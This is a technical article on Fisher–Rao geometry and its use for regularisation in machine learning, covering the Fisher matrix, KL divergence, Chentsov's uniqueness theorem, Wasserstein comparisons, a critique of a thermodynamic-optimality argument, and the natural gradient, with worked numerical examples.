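# Fisher–Rao geometry as a regularisation principle in machine learning

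## Background: measuring the distance between two models

Fisher–Rao geometry is a branch of statistics that treats probability distributions as points in a space and measures the distance between two of them by how easily they could be told apart from data. It matters to machine learning because most of its models amount to probability distributions. An image classifier turns a picture into a probability for each label, and a language model turns a text into a probability for each possible next word. Two such models can make the same predictions even when their internal numbers differ greatly, and a slight difference in those numbers can lead to quite different predictions. Researchers have therefore proposed the Fisher–Rao distance as the right measure for regularisation.

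Regularisation means adding a preference among models that fit the training data. Training needs one because the data seldom determine a single model. A large network often has more parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights) than training examples, and many settings of the weights then fit the examples equally well. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) studies linear regression in this regime, where equally good fits can have different errors on new data. A model generalises when its predictions stay accurate on new examples from the same source as the training data. It is robust when they stay accurate despite disturbances such as deliberately altered inputs or wrong labels in the training set.

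An explicit regulariser usually has the form

loss(θ) + λ · D(θ, θ₀)

where θ is the list of weights, θ₀ is the reference model from which the penalty discourages departure, D measures how far the two are apart, and λ sets the strength. The reference can be a network with all weights at zero, an earlier version of the same network, or the model as it stood one training step ago. Grosse (2021), in *Chapter 3*, of a set of lecture notes on neural network training, calls the last kind a proximity term, and gives squared Euclidean distance and KL divergence (defined below) as the standard choices of D. Everything in the proposal turns on that choice.

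### Why distance between weights misleads

The default measure is the squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared differences between the two models' weights. The same distance can correspond to very different changes in the distribution a model represents. For example, shifting the mean μ of a normal distribution from 0 to 1 moves its parameters by a distance of 1, whatever its standard deviation σ. At σ = 1, the best guess at which of the two curves a single draw came from is right 69% of the time. At σ = 10, the curves almost coincide and the best guess is right only 52% of the time.

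The Fisher–Rao length of the shift is its size divided by σ, so the same shift has length 1 for the narrow curve and 0.1 for the wide one. Costa, Santos and Strapasson (2012), in *Fisher information distance*, use a similar comparison to argue that no Euclidean distance on the (μ, σ) plane can reflect how dissimilar the distributions are.

Layered models add a second problem. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) make identical predictions, yet the Euclidean distance between them is about 9. Neural networks have many redundancies like this one, so a penalty on weight distance can be large even when the predictions don't change.

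### From the Fisher matrix to a distance

A parametric model is a family of distributions p(x; θ), one for each value of θ. The Fisher matrix at θ comes from the log-probability of an outcome. Take its gradient with respect to θ, multiply that gradient by its own transpose to get a matrix, and average over outcomes drawn from the model itself:

F(θ) = E[ ∇log p(x; θ) · ∇log p(x; θ)ᵀ ]

With one parameter, F is the average squared slope of the log-probability with respect to θ. A large value means that a small change in θ changes the probabilities a lot. For the normal distribution, which has two parameters, F is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/σ² for the mean and 2/σ² for the standard deviation.

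The link to telling distributions apart is a theorem of the statistician C. R. Rao. From n independent observations, no unbiased estimator of a single parameter can have a variance below 1/(nF). Where F is small, then, even the best use of the data leaves θ uncertain. Rao proved this in 1945, at the age of 25, and as Nielsen (2013), in *Cramér-Rao Lower Bound and Information Geometry*, recounts, the same paper brought differential geometry into statistics. (Harold Hotelling had considered the distance in a handwritten note of 1929, but it was Rao's paper that founded the field.)

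The construction is short. Rao (1992), in *Information and the Accuracy Attainable in the Estimation of Statistical Parameters*, a reprint of the 1945 paper, compares two populations with neighbouring parameters θ and θ + dθ. At each outcome the probability changes by some amount dp. Rao takes the relative change dp/p, squares it and averages over outcomes, which gives

ds² = dθᵀ F(θ) dθ

This rule for the length of a small step is the Fisher–Rao metric. It varies from place to place, like the scale of a map that stretches some regions and shrinks others. Adding up the small steps along a path gives the path's length, and the Fisher–Rao distance between two distributions is the length of the shortest path between them. (The metric is also, up to a constant factor, the only one with a certain invariance, which the next section takes up.)

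Unlike Euclidean distance, the Fisher–Rao distance does not depend on how the model is parameterised. When the mean of a normal distribution stays fixed and σ rises from 1 to 10, the Euclidean distance is 9 if the second parameter is σ, 99 if it is the variance σ², and 2.3 if it is log σ. The Fisher–Rao distance is √2 · ln 10, or about 3.26, in all three cases. Nielsen (2024), in *Approximation and bounding techniques for the Fisher-Rao distances between parametric statistical models*, works through these three coordinate systems, in which the Fisher matrix changes but the length it assigns to a given step does not.

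The textbook definition assumes that different values of θ give different distributions. Neural networks violate this assumption, as does the model with weights a and b. The Fisher length is zero along any direction that leaves every prediction unchanged. This is desirable for a penalty, because it doesn't discourage changes that have no effect on the predictions. But it also makes F singular, which is a problem for methods that invert it, such as the natural gradient, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by F⁻¹.

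### Three matrices with one name

A classifier or regression model specifies the probability of a label y given an input x, but not the distribution of the inputs. Computing its Fisher matrix therefore requires two choices, which researchers make in three different ways.

| Matrix | Inputs come from | Labels come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population Fisher | the true input distribution | the model's own predictions |
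| Sample Fisher | the training set | the model's own predictions |
| Empirical Fisher | the training set | the training labels |

The first two names follow Amari and colleagues. Nobody knows the true input distribution exactly, but the first two matrices don't need human labels, so extra unlabelled inputs can improve the estimate of the population Fisher.

The third matrix, the empirical Fisher, can be misleading. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) point out in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that it is not a statistical estimate of the other two, because its labels do not come from the model. For example, if a model of a coin gives heads a probability of 0.9, its Fisher matrix is the single number 1/(0.9 × 0.1), or 11.1. The empirical Fisher depends on the tosses in the training set. It is 1.2 if they are all heads, 50.6 if half are heads,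 and 11.1 if 90% are heads, which is when the model is already right.

The terminology is also inconsistent. Kunstner and colleagues note that authors close to statistics often write "empirical Fisher" for what the table lists as the sample Fisher, while machine-learning authors use it for the version with training labels. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) criticises papers for often calling the empirical matrix simply "the Fisher", and recommends the true Fisher wherever feasible. A paper that reports success with "the Fisher" may therefore have used any of the three matrices.

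For networks, the sample Fisher has a second form that is easier to compute with. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), a tutorial, derives it by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the current weights, keeping the loss function unchanged, and taking second derivatives. This gives the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, the sum of Jᵀ H J over the training inputs, where J holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights and H the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. For squared-error regression and the usual classification loss, it equals the sample Fisher up to the scaling of the loss. In classification, H is diag(p) − p pᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. This is the Fisher matrix of the prediction with respect to the raw output scores, so the much larger Fisher matrix for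 the weights can be computed from these small matrices and the network's derivatives.

### KL divergence, the local stand-in

Machine learning more often compares distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over outcomes drawn from p, of the log of the ratio of their probabilities under p and q. Grosse interprets it as the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from p with a code built for q. It is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. It isn't a distance, because swapping p and q can change its value and it can violate the triangle inequality (the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route).

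Close to agreement these defects fade. As a function of q, the divergence has its minimum, zero, at q = p, so its slope there is zero too, and the first term that survives in a Taylor expansion is quadratic. The matrix of that quadratic term is the Fisher matrix. For a small change δ in the parameters,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ F δ ≈ ½ d²

where d is the Fisher–Rao distance. Miyamoto, Meneghetti and colleagues (2023), in *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher–Rao Distance*, state the relation precisely: the error shrinks faster than d² as the distributions approach each other. For two normal distributions with the same σ, KL is exactly half the squared length of the mean shift, however large the shift.

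### The sphere of probabilities

For a categorical distribution, meaning a list of probabilities over a fixed set of outcomes, the distance has a closed form:

d(p, q) = 2 arccos( Σᵢ √(pᵢ qᵢ) )

A change of coordinates explains the formula. In terms of probabilities, the metric is ds² = Σᵢ dpᵢ²/pᵢ. Substituting zᵢ = 2√pᵢ turns each term into dzᵢ², so the metric becomes the ordinary Euclidean one. The probabilities add up to 1, so the squares of the zᵢ add up to 4, and every distribution is a point on the part of a sphere of radius 2 where no coordinate is negative. The shortest path between two distributions is an arc of a great circle. The sum in the formula is the cosine of the angle between the two points, and the length of the arc is twice that angle. Rao credits this picture, on a sphere of radius 1, to the statistician Bhattacharyya.

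Two features of the sphere matter for penalties. First, the distance between two distributions is at most π, which it reaches when they have no outcome in common. Second, the same change in probability covers more distance when the outcome is rare, which Cheng and Tong (2025), in *An approach to Fisher-Rao metric for infinite dimensional non-parametric information geometry*, trace to the division by p in the metric. With two possible outcomes, moving a probability from 0.50 to 0.51 covers a length of 0.020, and moving it from 0.01 to 0.02 covers 0.083. The exact path matters much less. *How Inefficient Is Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) proves that the straight path, on which each probability changes at a steady rate, is at most π/(2√2) times as long as the arc, or about 11% longer.

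Most families of distributions have no closed-form distance like this one. Miyamoto and colleagues list about two dozen that do. In general, finding the distance requires solving differential equations for the shortest path. Nielsen (2024) notes that no formula exists even for normal distributions in several dimensions.

The distance also depends on which family of distributions the path may pass through. Between two normal distributions with σ = 1 and means 1 apart, the distance is 1 if σ must stay at 1. If σ may vary, the formula of Costa and colleagues gives 0.980, because the shortest path passes through slightly wider distributions, where the same shift in mean adds less length. If the path may pass through any density, the sphere formula applies, with an integral in place of the sum, and gives 0.979. A neural network is a restricted and very complicated family. The length of the arc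 between two of its predictions is easy to compute, but it is only a lower bound on the length of any path the network could follow.

### Two outcomes, near and far

With only two outcomes, the formula reduces to 2 |arcsin √p − arcsin √q|, so a coin can illustrate everything above. The table compares an even coin, with probability 0.5 of heads, to a slightly biased coin and one that almost always lands heads. The last two rows show the quadratic ½ δᵀ F δ, with F computed once, at the even coin. A Fisher penalty takes this form when it stores the matrix of the reference model.

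| Measure | 0.5 against 0.6 | 0.5 against 0.999 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fisher–Rao distance | 0.201 | 1.51 |
| Half its square | 0.0203 | 1.14 |
| KL, averaging over the even coin | 0.0204 | 2.76 |
| KL, averaging over the biased coin | 0.0201 | 0.69 |
| Quadratic, with the probability as parameter | 0.0200 | 0.50 |
| Quadratic, with the log-odds as parameter | 0.0206 | 5.96 |

The last five rows agree to within about 3% in the first column but range from 0.50 to 5.96 in the second. The two KL values differ by a factor of four because of tails, which the biased coin gives a probability of one in a thousand. Under the even coin, tails comes up half the time and adds log(0.5/0.001), about 6.2, to the average each time, whereas under the biased coin it almost never comes up. If the biased coin were certain to land heads, the KL value averaged over the even coin would be infinite, while half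 the squared distance would be only 1.23.

In the quadratic rows, the choice between probability and log-odds changes the penalty twelvefold over a long move. This is because a quadratic with a frozen matrix depends on the coordinates, whereas the Fisher–Rao distance is the same in all of them. Finding the shortest path through a space of millions of weights is impractical, so penalties for large networks use one of these substitutes or the arc between individual predictions. The choice hardly matters while training stays close to the reference model, but once the model has moved far, an experiment with one penalty is weak evidence about the others.

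## Proofs that the Fisher–Rao metric is the only natural choice, and what they leave open

The Fisher–Rao metric owes much of its standing to a uniqueness theorem by the Soviet mathematician N. N. Chentsov (also spelled Čencov). Countless rules can measure the length of a small step between two probability distributions, but Chentsov proved that only the Fisher–Rao metric and its constant multiples are unaffected by irrelevant detail in how people record outcomes. Several later papers extend the theorem, and one from 2026 uses it to argue that Fisher–Rao regularisation is the best possible kind. The theorem is sound, but it does not prove enough to support that argument.

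### Chentsov's theorem

A statistic is any function of the data, such as the number of heads in ten coin tosses. Dowty (2017), in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*, calls a statistic sufficient for a set of distributions if the conditional distribution of the data, given the value of the statistic, is the same for every distribution in the set. The number of heads is sufficient for a coin of unknown bias. Given seven heads, the 120 possible orders are equally likely whatever the bias, so the order gives no further information about it.

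A Markov map goes in the opposite direction, adding irrelevant detail by splitting each outcome into one or more finer outcomes, in proportions that are the same for every distribution. Suppose a forecast gives probabilities for rain and no rain, and somebody rolls a fair die on every rainy day and records the result. "Rain" is now six outcomes, each with a sixth of rain's original probability. Merging the six recovers the original record, and this merging is a sufficient statistic because the die's probabilities don't depend on the chance of rain.

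Montúfar, Rauh and Ay (2014), in *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes*, state the theorem for finite sets of outcomes. Suppose that for every number of outcomes m ≥ 2 there is a Riemannian metric on the distributions that give each outcome a positive probability. (A Riemannian metric assigns a squared length to every small step, in a way that is quadratic in the step and varies smoothly with the starting point.) Suppose also that every Markov map leaves all lengths unchanged. Then there is a constant C > 0 such that the squared length of a step from p is

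C · Σᵢ uᵢ² / pᵢ

where uᵢ is the change in the probability of outcome i. Conversely, every family of metrics of this form has the property. With C = 1 this is the Fisher–Rao metric.

The condition is restrictive because it links spaces of different sizes. If the number of outcomes stays fixed, the only Markov maps are relabellings, which leave many metrics unchanged, including the Euclidean one. In another form of the result, described in *Extending the Fisher metric to density matrices*, the Fisher–Rao metric is, up to a constant, the only one under which random processing of the outcomes can never lengthen a step. This form fits the idea that the metric measures how easily distributions can be told apart, since random processing can't make that easier.

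### How splitting outcomes fixes the metric

The proof for finite sets starts at the uniform distribution on n outcomes. Relabelling the outcomes leaves this distribution unchanged, so the metric there must treat all outcomes alike. A step away from the uniform distribution changes the probabilities by amounts uᵢ that sum to zero, and the only quadratic forms on such steps that relabelling leaves unchanged are multiples of Σ uᵢ². The squared length of a step is therefore cₙ Σ uᵢ² for some constant cₙ.

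Splitting every outcome into k equal parts gives the uniform distribution on nk outcomes. Each change uᵢ becomes k changes of uᵢ/k, so the sum of squares falls by a factor of k. Lengths must stay the same, so the multiplier for nk outcomes is k · cₙ. Swapping the roles of n and k shows that it is also n · cₖ, so cₙ/n is the same number C for every n. The squared length at the uniform distribution is therefore C · n · Σ uᵢ², which equals C · Σ uᵢ²/pᵢ because every pᵢ is 1/n.

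The next case is a distribution whose probabilities are fractions with a common denominator, pᵢ = aᵢ/N. Splitting each outcome i into aᵢ equal parts produces the uniform distribution on N outcomes, where the metric is already fixed. The step has squared length C · N · Σ aᵢ(uᵢ/aᵢ)², which simplifies to the same formula, C · Σ uᵢ²/pᵢ. Every other distribution is a limit of such distributions, and the metric varies continuously, so the formula holds everywhere.

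For example, let an event have probability 1/4 and raise it by a small amount δ. The probability that it doesn't happen falls from 3/4 by the same amount. Split "doesn't happen" into three equal outcomes, so that there are four outcomes with probability 1/4 each. Their changes are δ, −δ/3, −δ/3 and −δ/3. With C = 1, the rule for the uniform distribution gives

4 · (δ² + 3 · δ²/9) = (16/3) δ²

and the general formula, applied to the original two outcomes, gives

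δ²/(1/4) + δ²/(3/4) = 4δ² + (4/3)δ² = (16/3) δ²

The squared Euclidean length is 2δ² before the split and (4/3)δ² after it, although nothing about the event has changed.

### From lists of outcomes to neural networks

The finite theorem doesn't cover continuous data, but Dowty describes two extensions that do. Ay and colleagues showed that the Fisher–Rao metric is the only one, up to scale, that is defined on all models over a given smooth space of data and invariant under every sufficient statistic. Bauer and colleagues required only invariance under smooth, invertible relabellings of the data, but assumed that the data space is compact and has at least two dimensions. Both results concern metrics on very large collections of distributions. Dowty points out that a single family could still have a different natural metric, if that metric doesn't extend to all the unrelated distributions around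 it.

Dowty closes this gap for exponential families, such as the normal, Poisson and categorical distributions, in which the density is proportional to exp(θ · T(x)) for some function T of the data. The theorem assumes that n independent observations multiply every squared length by n, that replacing the observations by their average value of T leaves lengths unchanged, and that a weak form of continuity holds. By the central limit theorem, the average of T becomes normally distributed as n grows. After rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1, this limiting distribution is the same for every member of the family. The length of a step can then depend only on its size in standard deviations, which is the Fisher length up to a constant.

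A neural network is not an exponential family in its weights, so Dowty's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But a classifier's prediction on a single input is a list of probabilities, so the finite theorem is enough there. Uniqueness partly fails when we combine the lengths from different inputs.

Lebanon (2012), in *An Extended Čencov-Campbell Characterization of Conditional Information Geometry*, was the first to attempt a theorem for models that predict an output from an input. The proof follows the route above, from constant tables to rational ones to the rest, and builds on L. L. Campbell's extension of Chentsov's result to lists of positive numbers that need not add up to 1. Lebanon arrives at the product Fisher metric, which takes the squared Fisher–Rao length of the change in prediction on each input and adds these with equal weight.

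Montúfar and colleagues found a flaw in Lebanon's maps, which can turn a table of predictions, with one row per input, into one whose rows no longer add up to 1. They therefore used maps that keep every row a probability distribution. If these maps copy every input the same number of times, any invariant metric must be a plain average over inputs. If some inputs may have more copies than others, no metric is invariant.

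For example, suppose a classifier has two possible inputs, and a change in its weights moves the prediction on input 1 by a squared length of 1 and leaves the prediction on input 2 unchanged. The unweighted average of the squared lengths is 1/2. If we record input 1 as two versions that the classifier treats identically, the average over the three inputs becomes 2/3, although the classifier and the change in its weights are the same.

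Weighting the inputs by their probabilities solves the problem, because the two versions of input 1 then share its weight. But those probabilities have to come from outside the theorem. Montúfar and colleagues conclude that the right metric depends on the problem and on whether a natural input distribution exists and is known. Choosing between the population and the sample Fisher means choosing input weights, so Chentsov's theorem can't determine which to use. It also doesn't determine how much weight a penalty should give to inputs that are missing from the training set.

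### What the theorem does not choose

A regulariser needs a penalty D, a reference model θ₀ and a strength λ. Chentsov's theorem fixes only the behaviour of D for very small steps, up to a constant factor.

The uniqueness of the Fisher–Rao metric doesn't determine the penalty D for larger steps, even if D must also stay the same when a Markov map splits outcomes into parts with fixed proportions. Any penalty of the form Σ pᵢ f(qᵢ/pᵢ), where f is convex and f(1) = 0, meets this requirement, because the proportions cancel inside f and the parts add up to the original term. Examples are KL divergence, with f(t) = −log t, and the squared Hellinger distance, Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)², with f(t) = (1 − √t)². The squared Fisher–Rao distance doesn't have this form, but it also meets the requirement because it depends only on Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which splitting leaves unchanged.

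These penalties share a metric but differ for large changes, as with the coins in the previous section. The table scales them to match for small changes, and adds the Hellinger distance and the case of two distributions with no outcome in common.

| Penalty | Even coin against one with 0.999 heads | No outcome in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the squared Fisher–Rao distance | 1.14 | 4.93 |
| Twice the squared Hellinger distance | 1.08 | 4 |
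| KL, averaging over the even coin | 2.76 | infinite |
| KL, averaging over the biased coin | 0.69 | infinite |

If a network moves far from its reference, whether the penalty is bounded may well matter more than anything the theorem determines.

The theorem doesn't determine the reference model either, because its conditions single out no distribution. It also leaves the strength λ free, because it fixes the metric only up to C, so multiplying λ by any positive number is as legitimate as changing the unit of length. And the theorem involves no training data, true distribution or loss, so it can't imply anything about test error. For example, pulling an estimate towards an even coin helps when the coin is nearly even and hurts when it is heavily biased, whichever geometry is used to measure the pull.

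### Coordinates and the Wasserstein alternative

Independence from the choice of coordinates, a weaker reason that authors often give for preferring the Fisher–Rao metric, can't single it out alone, because any metric has this property if it is transformed correctly. In the earlier example, the Euclidean length of a move from σ = 1 to σ = 10 was 9, 99 or 2.3 only because each calculation applied the Euclidean rule afresh to new coordinates. If one instead defines the squared length as dσ² and translates that into the coordinate log σ, it becomes σ² · (d log σ)², and the length of the move is still 9.

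Arbel, Gretton and colleagues (2019) prove in *Kernelized Wasserstein Natural Gradient* that, in the limit of infinitely small training steps, natural-gradient descent follows the same path through the distributions in every coordinate system. This holds for both the Fisher–Rao metric and its main alternative, the Wasserstein metric.

The Wasserstein distance measures the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another, counting both how much moves and how far. The usual version is the square root of the smallest possible average squared distance moved. It therefore requires a distance between outcomes, which the Fisher–Rao metric does not use. Suppose one change to a temperature forecast moves a little probability from 20°C to 21°C, and another moves the same amount from 20°C to 40°C. If 21°C and 40°C started with equal probabilities, the two changes have the same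 Fisher–Rao length, but the second has a far greater Wasserstein length.

Chentsov's condition requires invariance under relabelling. This excludes the Wasserstein metric, because swapping the labels "21°C" and "40°C" changes the lengths it assigns. The requirement seems reasonable for unordered labels. But temperatures, prices and images can be near or far from one another, and a user may want the penalty to reflect that.

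For normal distributions, raising the mean by dμ moves every point by dμ, and raising the standard deviation by dσ moves a point that is z standard deviations from the mean by z · dσ. The average of z² is 1, so the squared Wasserstein length is dμ² + dσ². The Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions is therefore the Euclidean distance on the (μ, σ) plane, which Costa and colleagues reject as a measure of dissimilarity. This distance is intrinsic, but it measures how far the outcomes move, not how easily one could detect the change.

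The Fisher–Rao and Wasserstein geometries each have their own statistical theory. In *Wasserstein-Cramér-Rao Theory of Unbiased Estimation*, García Trillos, Jaffe and Sen (2025) compare two kinds of instability in an estimate. Variance measures how much the estimate changes from one sample to another, and sensitivity measures how much it changes when a tiny amount of noise is added to the same sample. Rao's bound uses the Fisher matrix to set a lower limit on the variance. García Trillos and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for the sensitivity, with a Wasserstein information matrix in place of the Fisher matrix.

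The two criteria can favour different estimators. Suppose the data are uniform between 0 and an unknown θ, which we can estimate by the largest observation or by twice the average. With θ = 1 and 100 observations, the largest observation has a variance of about 0.0001, against 0.0033 for twice the average. But the largest observation has a sensitivity of 1, against 0.04 for twice the average, because it passes on the whole error of a single observation while the average cancels many small errors. This result is about simple estimators, not networks, but it is a reason to doubt that one geometry can be best for both generalisation to new samples and robustness to altered inputs.

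The Wasserstein metric also works in cases where the Fisher–Rao metric fails. If one distribution always produces 0 and another always produces 0.001, they have no outcome in common, so their Fisher–Rao distance takes its largest possible value, π, while their Wasserstein distance is 0.001. Models that generate images by passing random noise through a network often have no density, but Arbel and colleagues note that the Wasserstein matrix is still well defined for them. They also report better training of image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets when the parametrisation is badly conditioned.

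### A claim of thermodynamic optimality

Caraffa (2026) makes the boldest use of Chentsov's theorem in this area, in *Thermodynamically Optimal Regularization under Information-Geometric Constraints*. The paper starts from Landauer's principle, which states that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Regularisation discards information, so Caraffa asks which regulariser would waste the least energy.

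The argument makes three assumptions:

- Intrinsic measure: the measure of information must not depend on the parametrisation.
- Maximum entropy: the learner's state of belief is the distribution with the highest entropy under known constraints. For a known mean and variance, this is the normal distribution.
- Quasi-static processes: the optimal process is infinitely slow.

From these Caraffa derives that the metric on beliefs must be Fisher–Rao, that the optimal penalty is the squared Fisher–Rao distance d(q, q*)² between the current belief q and a reference belief q*, and that the least possible energy is k_B T ln 2 · KL(q, q*). The proof has four steps:

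1. By the intrinsic-measure assumption and Chentsov's theorem, the metric is Fisher–Rao.
2. By the maximum-entropy assumption, beliefs form families such as the normal distributions, with the Fisher–Rao geometry.
3. In a quasi-static process, the information erased along a path is proportional to the path's Fisher–Rao length, so the best path is the shortest one.
4. Landauer's principle converts the erased information into energy, and for nearby beliefs that information corresponds to KL divergence.

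The first step has a gap because Chentsov's theorem requires invariance under sufficient statistics, while the proof assumes only invariance under changes of coordinates, which the Wasserstein metric also satisfies. A stronger assumption would close this gap, but the theorem would still determine only the metric and not the penalty, since KL divergence, the Hellinger distance and many others share that metric. Caraffa's longer companion paper, *Dissipative Learning* (2026), gets from the metric to a penalty by calling the squared distance "the natural choice", by analogy with squared Euclidean distance in flat space. That analogy can motivate the penalty, but it doesn't show that the penalty is the only optimal one.

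In the step about belief states, *Dissipative Learning* describes the beliefs as being about parameters. But the Fisher–Rao distance between two beliefs about weights is not the distance between two models' predictions. In the earlier model with weights a and b, let the beliefs about both weights be normal with a fixed standard deviation of 1. The distance between beliefs centred on (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) is then the Euclidean distance between those points, which is not zero even though both pairs of weights make identical predictions. The companion paper elsewhere claims that the distance depends only on the function a network computes. That is true of distances between predictions but not of distances between beliefs about weights, and the argument needs the distance to mean both.

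### Path length, squared distance and KL

The remaining steps use three quantities. The erased information is a path length in step 3, the optimal penalty is a squared distance, and the energy is a KL divergence. The three are easy to compare for a normal distribution with fixed σ.

| Shift of the mean | Path length | Squared distance | KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2σ | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 2σ | 2 | 4 | 2 |
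| 20σ | 20 | 400 | 200 |

Caraffa justifies the switch from length to KL by saying that the two correspond locally, but for small steps KL matches half the *squared* length. The ratio of length to KL is 1 in the middle row and 10 in the top row, and it grows without limit as the shift shrinks.

All three are smallest at the reference itself, but they give different results when traded off against fit to the data. Let σ = 1, let the reference mean be 0 and let the loss be ½(μ − 0.5)², so that the data favour a mean of 0.5. With λ = 1, a penalty on path length leaves the mean at 0, a penalty on squared distance moves it to 0.17, and a KL penalty moves it to 0.25. The last two penalties differ only by a factor that λ can absorb. The length penalty, however, leaves the mean at the reference when the evidence is weak and lets it move most of the way when the evidence is strong. If the data favour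 a mean of 5, the length penalty gives a mean of 4, while the squared-distance penalty gives 1.67.

In its formula for the squared distance, the companion paper uses yet another quantity, (τ − τ*)²/(2ττ*), for a change in the precision τ = 1/σ². For σ = 0.1 against σ = 1, this term is 49, while the true squared Fisher–Rao distance is 10.6.

### Does a quasi-static process prefer any path?

Physicists have a well-developed theory linking Fisher information to wasted energy. *Measuring thermodynamic length* (Crooks, 2007) studies a distance between equilibrium states of a physical system. *Far-from-Equilibrium Measurements of Thermodynamic Length* (Crooks, 2008) defines this distance through Fisher information, as the Fisher–Rao length of the path the system takes. This length bounds the energy that slow, finite-time transformations waste.

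For example, a spring-like trap can hold a microscopic bead in water. The bead jitters around the centre of the trap, and its position has a normal distribution. If the trap suddenly moves by two standard deviations, the bead settles around the new centre and releases an average of 2 k_B T of heat, which is k_B T times the KL divergence between the old distribution and the new one. If the trap instead moves the same distance in N equal jumps, and the bead settles after each, every jump has a KL divergence of ½(2/N)², so the total is 2/N. The average heat released is then 0.2 k_B T for ten jumps and 0.02 k_B T for a hundred.

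In general, N small jumps along a path of length L waste an energy of at least about L²/(2N), in units of k_B T. This is a discrete version of the result in *Decrease of Fisher information and the information geometry of evolution equations* (2018) that a path's thermodynamic divergence is at least the square of its length. A path twice as long as the shortest one wastes four times as much energy for any fixed number of jumps. But both amounts tend to zero as N grows, so in the infinitely slow limit that Caraffa assumes, no path wastes energy and the shortest one has no advantage.

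The energy formula fails for the same reason. For the bead, KL is 2 nats (2.9 bits), so Caraffa's least possible energy is 2 k_B T. The sudden move takes that much energy, but a slower move can reduce it by any factor.

A better argument would drop the quasi-static assumption and fix a finite duration, because the least waste is then proportional to the squared Fisher–Rao distance. But this would still only cover physical systems near equilibrium with their surroundings. A neural network's predicted probabilities are numbers in a computer's memory, and the energy needed to overwrite them has no known relation to the Fisher–Rao distance between the old and new distributions. *Dissipative Learning* itself puts the Landauer minimum for a training step at about 10⁻¹² joules and calls it negligible. A 500-watt processor uses that much energy in two femtoseconds.

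### The case against Euclidean penalties, and the predictions

Caraffa also argues that Euclidean penalties such as weight decay can be arbitrarily bad. For normal beliefs with a fixed σ, the squared Euclidean distance is σ² times the squared Fisher–Rao distance, and σ² can be any size. But a constant ratio only rescales λ, so with σ fixed the two penalties differ only in strength. They differ in more than strength when σ varies from one parameter to another, and the companion paper says the problem is worst in that case.

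The first of the theorem's three predictions is that Fisher–Rao regularisation is at least as energy-efficient as Euclidean regularisation. Efficiency here is the minimum energy that Landauer's principle requires for the information erased, divided by the energy actually used. If two training runs use the same energy, the one that erases less information therefore scores lower, yet Caraffa's optimal penalty is supposed to erase the least.

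The second prediction is that the performance gap between the two penalties grows with the curvature of the space of beliefs, as measured by how much the precision varies. For normal distributions, as Caraffa notes, the curvature is the same everywhere, so only the variation in precision could drive the gap. As a claim about variation in precision, the prediction is sensible and testable. The third prediction is that a "crystallization index", the product of spatial precision and temporal coherence, predicts overfitting and collapse in self-supervised learning (training without human labels).

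Caraffa proposes to test this by training identical models with each penalty and comparing their energy use and generalisation, but reports no experiments. The companion paper has no benchmarks either, and explicitly does not claim to offer a training procedure that is ready to implement or optimal. Caraffa calls the three assumptions "explicit modeling choices" and accepts that real training is far from quasi-static.

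## The natural gradient: a penalty on each training step

Chentsov's theorem determines how to measure small steps but not long ones. Training is a series of small steps, so the Fisher–Rao metric suits it well. The natural gradient uses this metric to limit how far each training step may change the model, which is a much weaker form of regularisation than a penalty towards a fixed reference model. The standard reference for the method is Amari's *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (1998).

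### Deriving the update

Gradient descent changes the weights by δ = −η∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is the step size. The same rule comes out of a small optimisation problem. Close to the current weights, a step δ changes the loss by about ∇Lᵀδ. This is a straight slope with no lowest point, so the step needs a penalty to keep it finite:

minimise over δ: ∇Lᵀδ + (1/η) · D(θ + δ, θ)

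If D is half the squared Euclidean length of δ, setting the derivative to zero gives ∇L + δ/η = 0, which is gradient descent. If D is the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, it is about ½ δᵀFδ for a small step. The condition is then ∇L + Fδ/η = 0, so

δ = −η F⁻¹∇L

This is the natural-gradient update, which Grosse (2022) derives this way in *Neural Net Training Dynamics*. Compared with gradient descent, it takes longer steps in directions that hardly affect the predictions and shorter steps in directions that affect them strongly.

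An older derivation fixes the length of the step instead of penalising it. In *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces*, Amari finds that, among all steps of the same small Riemannian length, the one that lowers the loss most points along −F⁻¹∇L when F is the metric. Trust-region policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method, similarly caps the KL divergence between an agent's behaviour before and after each update.

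### A reference that moves with the model

The penalty in this derivation discourages departure from the current model. After each step, the new model becomes the reference. At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, so the update is zero too, whatever F is. The step penalty therefore leaves the minima of the loss unchanged, whereas a penalty towards a fixed reference moves the optimum.

Suppose 90% of the coin flips in the training data are heads, and both methods start with the model's probability of heads, p, at 0.5. A fixed penalty of λ times the KL divergence between the even coin and the model, averaged over the even coin, moves the optimal p from 0.9 to (0.9 + 0.5λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 this is 0.7, and further training doesn't change it. The natural gradient changes p by η(0.9 − p) at each step, because the factor 1/(p(1 − p)) in the gradient cancels against the same factor in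 F. With η = ½, p goes from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85, and converges to 0.9.

The step penalty can still affect generalisation indirectly, for example through early stopping or implicit bias. In the coin example, stopping after one step gives the same answer as a fixed penalty with λ = 1, and stopping after two steps gives the same answer as λ = 1/3. Implicit bias arises because, when a network has many equally good fits, the path training takes can change which one it reaches. The next section works this out for linear models.

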